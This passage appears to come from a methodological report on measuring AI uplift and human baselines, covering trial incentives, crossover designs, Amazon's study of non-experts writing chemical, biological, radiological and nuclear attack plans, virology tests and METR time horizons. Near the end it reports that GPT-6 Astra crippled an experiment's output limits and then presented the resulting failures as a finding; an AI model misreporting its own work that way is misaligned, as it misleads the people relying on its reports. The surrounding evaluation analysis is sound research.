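An hourly wage pays people for taking part, whatever they achieve. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each finished task, but thought developers might split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. But an hourly wage gives people no reason to hurry. If everyone takes 10 percent longer, the percentage of time that AI saves stays the same, but the number of hours saved goes up.

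Rewarding speed is safer when everyone has the same task and a computer can check the result. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial in which programmers had an incentive to build a simple web server as fast as possible. Becker and colleagues cite its result as a 56 percent speedup for those with GitHub Copilot. METR found a 19 percent slowdown, but the two studies differed in programmers, tasks and AI tools as well as pay, so the gap can't be attributed to the incentive.

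Hong and colleagues paid participants an hourly wage plus a bonus for completing the study. The bonus should reduce dropout in both groups, but it gives people little reason to try harder.

Paying participants for success brings their motivation closer to an attacker's. Romero-Severson and colleagues see this as a possible reason to pay participants, but warn that money could attract people who approach the task differently from everyone else. They also say payment should not be so high that it becomes coercive.

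The reward also affects the two groups differently, because the control group can use AI to earn it only by cheating. Suppose a reward makes everyone try harder, and the true success rates rise from 10 to 15 percent without AI and from 40 to 50 percent with it. The true uplift grows from 30 to 35 percentage points. But if a fifth of the control group also starts using AI secretly, that group's success rate will be 22 percent and the measured uplift will be 28 points. The researchers would conclude that the reward made little difference, when it had increased both the uplift and the cheating.

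Some participants cheat even when their pay doesn't depend on their performance. METR paid developers by the hour, but when its researchers checked 54 screen recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, they found AI use in 3, apparently by accident in at least one case. They also removed one developer from the trial for widespread cheating.

### Persuaders paid for success

Some persuasion experiments have paid people for success, though these experiments compared people with AI models and did not measure uplift. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) asked people to steer quiz takers toward an assigned answer, right or wrong, in an online chat. The persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer, and the quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 59.9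 percent of the time when the persuader was a person and 67.5 percent of the time when it was the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Liu and colleagues argue that comparing AI with unmotivated people can exaggerate its advantage. That is plausible, but they offered money to all the human persuaders, so their experiment can't show how much the money helped.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) offered several groups of people different rewards for changing strangers' views on British policy issues. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after each conversation.

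| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Reward for success | Paid research and live practice | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | None | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | £24 | Prizes of up to £1,000 and about £8 per conversation | 3 hours | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | £30 | The same prizes and about £8.50 per conversation | 9.5 hours | 4.6 points |
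| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | The same prizes and about £10 per conversation | 23 hours | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | The same prizes only | None | 5.9 points |

AI's lead was smaller over groups that were offered larger rewards for success, but those groups also had more skill or practice. The canvassers earned by far the most per hour but did only about as well as the tournament winners, so high pay does not guarantee persuasiveness.

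Selection alone may not explain why the tournament winners were more persuasive. They were about the top tenth of 1,154 online workers, and they shifted opinions by 2.5 points more than ordinary workers did. Within the groups in the study, the standard deviation of people's persuasiveness was about 0.7 points. If ordinary workers vary by the same amount, even perfectly selecting the best tenth would raise the average by only about 1.2 points. Money, practice and chance could all have contributed to the rest.

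To isolate the effect of a reward on uplift, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of having the model or not and being offered the reward or not. Like a comparison of novices' and experts' uplift, this would take about four times as many participants as an ordinary trial to reach the same precision. The researchers would also have to prevent cheating. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in text from an AI model, a sensible precaution for written uplift tasks too.

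### AI literacy and training

AI literacy, or skill at getting useful work from AI models, mainly affects the scores of people who can use a model in the study. A researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used AI tools would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about them.

Suppose 10 percent of people succeed at a task without AI, and that with AI, 20 percent of unskilled users and 40 percent of skilled users succeed. The measured uplift will be 14 percentage points if 20 percent of participants are skilled users, and 26 points if 80 percent are. Two teams could therefore get quite different results from the same model and task just because one advertised at a university and the other at a community center.

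Training all participants before random assignment, as Hong and colleagues did, is usually the best design, although it teaches the control group to use tools that the researchers then forbid.

It is less clear how much training people need. METR trained its developers on Cursor, an AI code editor, during a half-hour call and sent occasional tips afterwards. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial did no better with AI than those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of using it.

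The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked about 25 percent faster with AI, which seemed to suggest that the benefits come after long practice. But after the paper came out, a second developer corrected their earlier answer and reported more than 100 hours of Cursor use before the trial. Including that person reduces the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. These are too few people to establish how much practice matters. Becker and colleagues add that heavy users may get worse at working without AI, so practice could increase the measured benefit even if it doesn't make people any better with AI.

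Practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers measure AI literacy during recruitment and balance it between the groups, or adjust for it in the analysis. Balancing is especially useful in small trials, where chance could easily put most of the skilled users in one group. Researchers can also report uplift separately for skilled and unskilled users, as long as they measure skill before the trial. If they measure it afterwards, people who did well with the model may rate themselves as more skilled.

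How skilled participants should be depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. One interviewee complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with a model today from how well they might do after several years of practice. Participants with ordinary skills are suitable for measuring current performance. Later performance matters more for a model whose weights anyone can download and keep, and a trial of people with half an hour of training could seriously underestimate the risk.

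## Comparing people with each other or with their own earlier work

People in a trial differ in what they know, how hard they try and how well they use AI, and these differences can hide the effect of a model. Researchers can average them out by putting many people in each group. They can also have each person work both with and without the model and compare the two results. If they randomize the order, the design is called a crossover trial.

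Uplift studies usually compare separate groups of people. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, 15 were randomized trials with at least two groups.

### How many people each design needs

Suppose N people take part and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. Let ρ be the correlation between people's scores with the model and their scores without it. The variance of the estimated gain, which measures how much it would change if researchers repeated the trial with different people, is then:

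- separate groups of equal size: 4σ² / N
- each person working both ways: 2σ²(1 − ρ) / N

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive more general versions of both formulas. When ρ is close to 1, people who do well without the model also do well with it, so subtracting one of a person's scores from the other removes most of the differences between people.

For example, suppose a model adds 10 points on a 100-point scale and scores have a standard deviation of 20. For a 90 percent chance of detecting the gain, separate groups need about 170 people in total. If each person works both ways, the number depends on the correlation:

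| Correlation between a person's two scores | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 35 |

Even if people's two scores are uncorrelated, a crossover trial needs only half as many people as a trial with separate groups, because each person supplies both scores. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a guide to crossover trials in medicine, gives the same rule of thumb. The smaller sample makes the design attractive for trials of experts, who are hard to recruit.

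The correlation between people's scores with and without the model may be low in uplift studies, though. If people mostly copy the model's answers, their own ability hardly affects their scores when they use it, so comparing them with their own earlier work removes less of the variation.

### Practice, fatigue and carry-over

People may do better in their second session because they have practiced, or worse because they are tired. Randomizing the order deals with both problems, as long as they affect both orders equally. Carry-over, where what people did in the first session changes how they respond to the second, is harder to deal with. For instance, they may remember what the model taught them.

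In the following example, people score 40 without the model, the model adds 10 points and practice adds 6 points to the second session:

| Order | First session | Second session | Apparent gain from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model, then with it | 40 | 56 | 16 |
| With the model, then without it | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| With the model, then without it, if people retain 8 points of what it taught them | 50 | 54 | −4 |

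The first two rows average 10 points, the correct answer. If people retain what they learned, the first and third rows average only 6. Ho and Min (2025) point out in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that randomizing the order works only if carry-over is the same in both directions, which researchers can't check in advance. Carry-over probably differs by direction in uplift studies, since people learn things from a good model that they might not learn from a search engine.

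Drug trials usually leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can wear off. *Designing and conducting proof-of-concept chronic pain analgesic clinical trials* recommends separate groups when a drug's effects last a long or unknown time. Learning is a similar effect, since a gap may help people forget particular answers, but they are likely to keep a useful method.

Participants also drop out during the gaps between sessions. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a crossover trial with 28 days between sessions. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 17 did not come back. The researchers tested for carry-over among the remaining 51 and found no sign of it (P = 0.554).

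That result is only weak evidence against carry-over. Liu and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, a test for carry-over has less power than a test of the treatment effect that uses only first-session data. In the earlier example with 35 people and a correlation of 0.6, researchers would have only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a carry-over of 8 points.

Liu and Zhang still favor comparing people with themselves, but they want researchers to explain beforehand why carry-over should be similar in both orders, and to report how large a difference in carry-over would overturn the result. Because the bias is half that difference, carry-over would have to differ by 20 points, a large amount, to account for all of a measured 10-point gain.

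Giving people different tasks in each condition prevents them from reusing answers. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), each of 15 readers assessed nine different cases, three without AI and three with each of two AI systems. They spread the work over two weeks to limit fatigue. This design suits short tasks, but few volunteers would complete nine tasks that each take a day, such as writing an attack plan.

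Separate groups avoid carry-over, but people know whether they have AI. Kelly and colleagues warn that those without it may lose motivation, which exaggerates uplift, or work harder to prove they can compete, which hides it. A crossover gives everyone a turn with the model, but participants can still be unhappy to work without it. METR found that developers in its study held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

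### Amazon's three-group study

Gupta and colleagues used both kinds of comparison in Amazon's study of attack plans by 527 non-experts. Each participant worked on a single scenario. The researchers tried to give the three groups a similar mix of experience with AI:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised the same plan with the model | 178 |
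| Control only | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part | 178 |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part | 175 |

The published group sizes add up to 531, slightly more than the stated total. Everyone in the crossover group worked without the model first, so the group provides a before-and-after comparison rather than a crossover in the usual sense.

Gupta and colleagues estimated two effects. "Generative uplift" is the model's effect on writing a plan from scratch. They measured it by comparing the treatment group with everyone who worked without the model on the first day. This made both of the other groups controls, which cut the variance by about a quarter compared with using just one. "Revisionist uplift" is the improvement in the crossover group's own plans between the first day and the second.

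Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Two technical experts and two specialists in how attackers operate scored each plan, and another expert stepped in if two scores were far apart. Facilitators had removed remarks such as "the LLM told me". Graders might still have recognized a model's writing style, but blinding them was worthwhile.

The experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales, and estimated various chances of success from 0 to 100 percent. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" if at least one of these measures passed two tests:

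- The difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, after a Bonferroni correction for testing many measures.
- The increase was at least 10 percent of the scale, which is 10 percentage points for an estimated chance of success.

The same measure had to pass both tests for creating a plan and again for revising one. Only the radiological domain met this rule:

| Domain | People | Material uplift | What the researchers reported |
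|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | No | Some operational gains from revising plans, no technical gains |
| Biological | 139 | No | The least sign of uplift |
| Radiological | 120 | Yes | Clearest technical gains in creating plans |
| Nuclear | 135 | No | No material gains |

Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological result as slightly above the threshold. Amazon responded by changing the model's training and its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when tested again.

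In at least one domain, the effects on creating plans and on revising them were both statistically significant but went in opposite directions, which a single average would have hidden.

### The missing fourth group

The estimate for creating a plan compares people who all had six hours, while the estimate for revising one compares plans after six hours with plans after ten. Any improvement on the second day therefore reflects not only the model's help but also four more hours of work, time to reflect and practice at the task.

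The grading instructions may have reduced this problem. Graders were told not to penalize brief bullet points if they were fairly sure the writer could have supplied the details with more time. But people can also use four hours to correct mistakes or find a missing step, and those improvements would still raise their scores.

More time did not always produce a better plan. In the radiological domain, technical experts gave plans written with the model an average 28 percent chance of successful delivery, compared with 17 percent for plans written without the model and then revised with it. Perhaps people who started without the model stuck to weak ideas. Operational experts favored the revised plans, giving them 28 percent compared with 21 percent for plans written with the model. They favored the revised plans by similar or larger margins in the chemical and biological domains. The revised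 plans' advantages could come from the model, the extra time or both.

A fourth group that revised its plans without the model would separate the two:

uplift from revising = (improvement with the model) − (improvement without it)

Suppose the crossover group improves from 30 to 44 points on a 100-point scale, and a fourth group improves from 30 to 39 using only the search engine. The model then accounts for 5 of the 14 points. Amazon's rule requires at least 10 points, so the result would pass if judged by the 14-point improvement but not by the 5-point effect.

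Amazon could have asked the control-only group back for the second day, with the same search engine. That would have required no new participants, but it would have added 178 four-hour sessions and about 25 percent more plans to grade.

The estimate would also become less precise. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 and each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.6, a comparison with 45 people per group would have about a 75 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect, before any correction for multiple tests. The before-and-after comparison has a 96 percent chance, but the effect it measures includes the effect of the extra time. With the fourth group, the estimate for revising would be about as precise as the one for creating a plan.

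A medical study shows how much difference such a group can make. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had 20 doctors work on 302 difficult cases. Two doctors read each case and listed possible diagnoses without any tools. One then revised their own list using search engines and other standard resources, while the other could also use AMIE, a medical AI model from Google.

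| Tools for the revision | Correct diagnosis on the first list | Correct diagnosis on the revised list | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and standard resources | 36.1% | 44.4% | 8.3 points |
| AMIE as well | 31.2% | 51.7% | 20.5 points |

The 31.2 percent is calculated from the study's counts of lists that gained or lost the correct diagnosis. A study with only the AMIE group would have attributed the full 20.5-point improvement to the model. Subtracting the improvement with search leaves about 12 points. Both groups spent just over seven minutes on each revision, so time does not explain the remaining gap.

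The comparison is an imperfect guide to Amazon's study because the doctors had no tools for their first lists, so the 8.3 points include the benefit of search as well as a second look. People who had already used a search engine for six hours might improve less in another four.

### Requiring both effects

Amazon's rule is strict because a model has to help with both creating and revising plans. Suppose each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and that the two are independent:

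| What counts as uplift | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detection if both effects are real |
|---|---|---|
| An effect on creating plans | 5% | 80% |
| An effect on either | 10% | 96% |
| An effect on both | 0.25% | 64% |

The size requirement makes detection even harder. If a model's true effect is exactly 10 percent of the scale, the measured effect will be below 10 percent about half the time. Such a model would pass in both comparisons only about a quarter of the time on any one measure, though with many measures it would be more likely to pass on at least one.

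In Amazon's study, the two comparisons were not independent, because both used the crossover group's first-day scores. If that group scored poorly on the first day by chance, the model would look better at both creating and revising plans. Agreement between the two comparisons is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies.

Requiring both effects before calling a model dangerous is also hard to justify. An attacker can choose how to use a model, so a model that greatly helps people write plans from scratch is dangerous even if it is useless for revising them. Treating either effect as sufficient would fit the risk better.

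With only three groups, however, accepting either effect would mean that extra working time alone could produce a finding of uplift. The stricter rule prevents this because everyone in the comparison for creating plans had the same amount of time. The rule partly makes up for the missing group, but it misses models that help in only one way.

This matters most for the radiological result. The evidence that the model helped people create plans doesn't depend on the second day. But if much of the improvement from revising came from extra time, comparison with a fourth group could have reduced that effect to below 10 percent of the scale. Under Amazon's rule, the finding would then change to "no material uplift", although the model would be just as useful for writing a plan from scratch.

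The chemical result is uncertain in a different way. Gupta and colleagues say that the operational gains from revising approached the threshold, so a rule that accepted either effect might have come close to flagging this domain too. However, extra time could have inflated those gains.

In the biological and nuclear domains, extra time is unlikely to have hidden any uplift unless people were tired on the second day. But failing Amazon's rule doesn't show that the effect was small. Kelly and colleagues suggest considering equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the biological comparison for creating plans would have a margin of error of about 7 points. A measured gain of 4 points would fail the rule but still be compatible with a true gain of 11.

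## Comparing a model directly with people

Developers often have a model do a task alone, because running a model on a test can take minutes while a trial with people can take months. The model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, since a model that gets 40 percent on a virology exam could be far behind virologists or far ahead of them.

Researchers cannot randomly assign test-takers to be people or models. If the two get different questions, time or tools, those differences also affect the gap between their scores.

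### How researchers make a human baseline

Researchers have to decide who answers, which questions they get, how long they have, what they may use and how to summarize their scores. The choice of summary alone can change whether a model appears to outperform people. Suppose ten experts score 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 50 percent on an exam, and a model scores 40 percent. The model scores above the experts' mean of 22 percent but below the best expert's 50 percent.

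| Human reference | Expert score | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 22% | Ahead by 18 points |
| Median expert | 20% | Ahead by 20 points |
| Share of experts with a lower score | – | Outperforms 90% of experts |
| Best expert | 50% | Behind by 10 points |
| All ten together, if a question counts when any of them gets it right | At least 50% | Behind by at least 10 points |

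"Outperforms 90 percent of experts" sounds the most impressive, but the model still gets 60 percent of the questions wrong.

A comparison with the best people can make a strong model look weak. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, on how well models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20 percent of its games, while top human players win an estimated 85 percent. At the basic difficulty, the best model wins 98 percent. Casual players would presumably set a much lower baseline at either level.

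The choice of questions can change whether a model outscores experts, because nobody specializes in everything. Suppose each expert's field makes up a fifth of the exam, and each expert correctly answers 40 percent of the questions in that field and 15 percent of the rest, for an overall score of 20 percent. A model that scores 30 percent in every field outscores the experts on the whole exam but scores lower than each of them in their own field. The comparison within each expert's field is more relevant to a laboratory that can call in the right specialist.

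Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, argue that people often call models "super-human" based on human baselines that are too weak and too poorly documented to support the claim. They wrote a checklist for designing and reporting baselines, used it to review 115 published baselines, and found shortcomings in existing methods.

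In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the model's. If they summarize the human scores with something other than the average or the measure they used for the model, they have to explain why. With these details, a reader could spot most of the problems in the examples above.

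### The Virology Capabilities Test

Developers still use an expert baseline from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover practical problems in virology laboratories and leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading reasoning model of the time outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, even within their own specialties.

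That figure is a ranking. It means that about one expert in 17 did at least as well as the model, but it doesn't show how many questions the model got right or how far ahead it was. Comparing experts with the model within their own specialties is a good feature, because it doesn't penalize them for not knowing all of virology.

Percentiles also depend on how many questions each person answers. In a hypothetical case, every expert has the same ability and gets 22 percent of questions right in the long run, while a model scores 40 percent. If each expert answers only ten questions, the model will outperform about 84 percent of them. By luck, about 11 percent will tie with it and 5 percent will beat it. If each expert answers 100 questions, the model will outperform practically all of them, so its percentile rises from 84 to nearly 100 although nobody's ability has changed.

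Experts averaged only about 22 percent on the test, which seems low for questions written by their own colleagues. The scoring explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues describe a format in which people see four to ten statements and must pick out all the correct ones, with no partial credit. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80 percent of the time will get the whole question right only 21 percent of the time (0.8^7). At 90 percent accuracy per statement, that rises to 48 percent. A modest advantage on single statements can therefore more than double the score.

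Partial credit would show a smaller gap. Zhang and colleagues also scored their novices with a form of partial credit, counting how many statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. Assisted novices did better on this measure too.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, still uses the old expert score. It compares its model with an expert accuracy of 21.1 percent on the 107 questions, out of 279, that don't need images. That is close to the 22.2 percent that Zhang and colleagues give for experts, so leaving out the image questions seems to make little difference to people's scores. It could make a big difference to the score of a model that reads text well and images badly, and the report cautions against treating its results as a score on the full test.

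### Three headlines from one study

Zhang and colleagues' study, published in February 2026, supports three quite different headlines:

| Headline | Who is compared | What differs besides access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes novices four times as accurate | Novices with models and novices with the internet only | Little, since the participants come from the same pool |
| Novices with AI beat experts on three of four tests | Novices with models and experts without them | Training and time |
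| AI often does better without people | Models alone and novices using models | Choice of model, prompts and, on one task, the instructions |

All three headlines report the results accurately, except that the first uses an odds ratio of 4.16 loosely. Each would give newspaper readers a different idea of what AI does for novices.

The evidence for the three is not equally strong. Ten people without science backgrounds took the written tests, each of them sometimes with AI and sometimes without. These are the published expert comparisons, with a rough margin of error that assumes two assisted novices answered each question:

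| Test | Novices with models | Experts | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 27.7% | 22.2% | +5.5 points | ±8 points |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 31.0% | +10.3 points | ±11 points |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 32.5% | −7.2 points | ±10 points |

None of these differences clearly exceeds its margin of error. The real margins are probably larger, because the same few people answered many questions and the experts' averages are also uncertain. With other participants, the "three of four" result could easily have been two or four. But the 22.6-point gap between novices with and without AI on the virology test is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

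The evidence from Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices appeared to beat the best model, is even weaker. The study used 18 of its questions, each answered by one participant, so the novices' score of 0.278 corresponds to five correct answers. The best model's score of 0.211 would be about four. A difference of about one question is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions like these.

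### Why assisted novices fell behind the models

On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, models alone scored 60.5 percent and novices using models scored 42.2 percent. The novices could have closed most of that gap by copying a good model's answers.

About 83 percent of the participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and they suggest that relying too little on AI may partly explain the gap. Checking an answer is usually sensible, but it doesn't help much if the person checking knows less than the model and replaces right answers with wrong ones.

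Part of the gap may also come from which models people used. Participants could choose among several and had no way of knowing which was best at a given exam, while researchers who report the best model's score choose that model after seeing the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored about twice as high as the average one (0.211 versus 0.107).

A developer could therefore overestimate or underestimate what novices can do with a model. The model's own score would have overstated these novices' LAB-Bench score by 18 points. But the novices' score understates what a user who trusted the model slightly more could get, since anyone can copy an answer from a screen. On written tests, the model's own score is a better guide to the danger than the average novice's score. This doesn't apply in the laboratory, where someone still has to do the work by hand.

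It is harder to compare models and people fairly on longer tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' long virology exercise, people received the key research paper, while models had to find suitable literature on the web. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions people received for one section, so they graded people on seven criteria in that section and models on ten.

Another problem was that two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts in this exercise, and each refusal counted as zero. If four models could each score 60 percent but two refuse everything, their average is 30 percent. That average reflects what a user would get with the safeguards in place, but it understates how well the models could answer, which matters more if someone can get around the safeguards.

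### Experts had less time than novices

Unequal time limits also weaken the comparison with experts. Experts could use any resource except AI and their colleagues, but they had 15 to 30 minutes a question, while novices had up to 90 on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests. When assisted novices outscored experts, the extra time could account for some of their lead.

It is hard to say how much the difference in time affected the comparison. Assisted novices' scores rose during the session on most of the tests, including the one on human pathogens, so a 30-minute limit would probably have lowered them. Novices without AI hardly improved with time. Experts might have gained more from an extra hour than unassisted novices did, because experts know where to look and can recognize relevant sources.

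Participants had to enter their best answer every 30 minutes, so Zhang and colleagues could still compare the experts' answers with what assisted novices had entered at the half-hour mark. That would at least make the time spent similar.

Equal time would not make the comparison fair for every purpose, though. Someone planning an attack may have months, while a specialist advising them may have only an hour. The relevant comparison is then how well each does with the time they would really have. A full comparison would also include experts with AI. If they scored far above novices with AI, the models would have raised everyone's performance without removing the advantage of training. If the two groups scored about the same, training would no longer matter much on such questions.

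### How long software tasks take people

METR compares models with people by task length instead of by score. It times people on a range of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls this length the model's 50 percent time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

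The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of experience. On most of the longer tasks, they worked in the same computer environment as the models, could not use AI, and earned bonuses for finishing and for working faster than others. METR recorded their screens to catch cheating. In all, the researchers collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

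For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. To get it, the researchers multiply the times together and take the root, so one very slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's time horizon, they then assume:

chance that the model succeeds = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

The number β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever β is.

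Leaving out people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and two others give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours. Counting each failure as eight hours raises the mean to four, and even that may be too low, because the two who gave up might have needed much longer. If researchers use only the successful times, a model that can do the task gets credit for a two-hour task instead of a four-hour one.

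This is a serious issue for the longer tasks, because only 286 of 558 attempts at them succeeded. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures because people sometimes gave up out of boredom, after an interruption, or for lack of the right expertise. The bonuses also encouraged people to abandon a hard task and earn money on another. Kwa and colleagues accept that excluding failures probably makes models look less capable.

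Kwa and colleagues also measured the professionals' own time horizon by the method they use for models. The result was only about an hour and a half, although people who could spend up to eight hours on a task might be expected to have a horizon of about eight hours. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of 110 minutes, so by this measure it had already overtaken the professionals in 2025. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because of how they paid people. Without that explanation, the same data could have been reported as AI surpassing human engineers.

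Seven research-engineering tasks used a different rule. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, and a model had to reach the average score of those who used nearly all that time. These people were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the average and made the models look worse.

### Where the measured times run out

METR later expanded its collection to 228 tasks and continued its chart of time horizons until May 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the human time for 29 percent of these tasks is an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid measurement. Most of the long tasks have only such estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which have measured times.

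Timing people on long tasks is expensive. If 40 percent of people succeed at a 30-hour task, METR would need about ten attempts to get four successes, or up to 300 hours of skilled work for a single task. So human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which are also the ones needed to tell the strongest models apart.

Even accurate measurements of how long tasks take people are an uneven guide to how hard those tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

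How people spend their time may be part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes a task longer for people but not necessarily harder for a model.

### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. Kwa and colleagues took five real problems from one of METR's own software projects and timed both the project's maintainers, who look after its code, and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. These are two of the problems:

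| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing-file error | 5 minutes, acceptable as it was | 81 minutes, acceptable as it was | 16 |
| A flaw in a statistical method | 20 minutes, acceptable as it was | 113 minutes, but needed changes | 6 |

The second ratio is too low, because the contractor's 113 minutes did not produce finished work.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 30 minutes and β is 1. If the first problem is counted as a 5-minute task, the formula gives the model an 86 percent chance of solving it. If it is counted as an 81-minute task, the chance is 27 percent. The model and the problem are the same in both calculations, which differ only in whose completion time is used.

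Kwa and colleagues checked which prediction fit better by giving the problems to three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did. On the second problem, all three scored zero in every attempt. Five problems from a single project are weak evidence, though a gap this wide between maintainers and contractors is unlikely to be due to chance.

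The result makes sense because a model usually starts out knowing as little about a project as a contractor does. A maintainer may recognize a bug from the last time it appeared and know which file to open. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed down developers on projects they had known for years, which is consistent with this explanation.

The right reference group depends on the question. Contractors' times are relevant to a company considering freelancers to fix its software, and maintainers' times to a company hoping to replace its maintainers. Someone trying to break into unfamiliar software is in a position more like a contractor's. Describing a model's horizon as "the work of a human expert" obscures the difference between the two groups.

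The choice of human reference can change how fast AI seems to be improving. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Models' time horizons doubled about every 70 days on these problems, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

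Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too low for the easiest problems. Suppose the best model's true horizon grows from 30 minutes to four hours in a year, which is three doublings. If the estimates are a quarter of the real length for easy problems but correct for hard ones, the horizon will appear to grow from 7.5 minutes to four hours, which is five doublings. The doubling time will then appear to be about two and a half months instead of four.

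### An employer's own standard

Employers care more about whether they could use a model's work than about how the model compares with the average professional. Epoch AI tested whether it could use models' work by giving them tasks from its own office. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the results of the first round, which came out in October. Six models did 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart add that each model got roughly the background information a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

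The researchers graded the work against requirements they would apply to an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye call this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it.

When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who relied on the report would have drawn a false conclusion, even if it met every other requirement.

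Epoch's second round, in November, shows that the result of a comparison depends on which human standard is used. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. A reader could truthfully report either that AI matched a human worker on that task or that it fell short of what the employer expects of an employee.

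Suppose a task has 20 requirements, of which a contractor usually meets 15 and an employee has to meet all 20. A model that meets 16 does better than the contractor but falls short of the standard for employees. An employer whose staff already correct contractors' drafts could use the model instead of the contractors, but it can't use the model for work it wants to publish unchecked.

A contractor's level describes work that someone has done, as a human baseline should, while an employer's standard describes work that the employer would accept. Employees may also miss some requirements on a first attempt and fix them after a colleague comments, so expecting finished work from a model in a single attempt is a stricter test than many employees face.

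The choice of tasks also makes the November result look a little worse for AI. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping tasks that models can do keeps a test challenging, but it also makes models more likely to fail everything that remains. With the chart task included, the best model would probably have passed one task out of 12 in October instead of none out of 11.

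## How developers decide that uplift is significant

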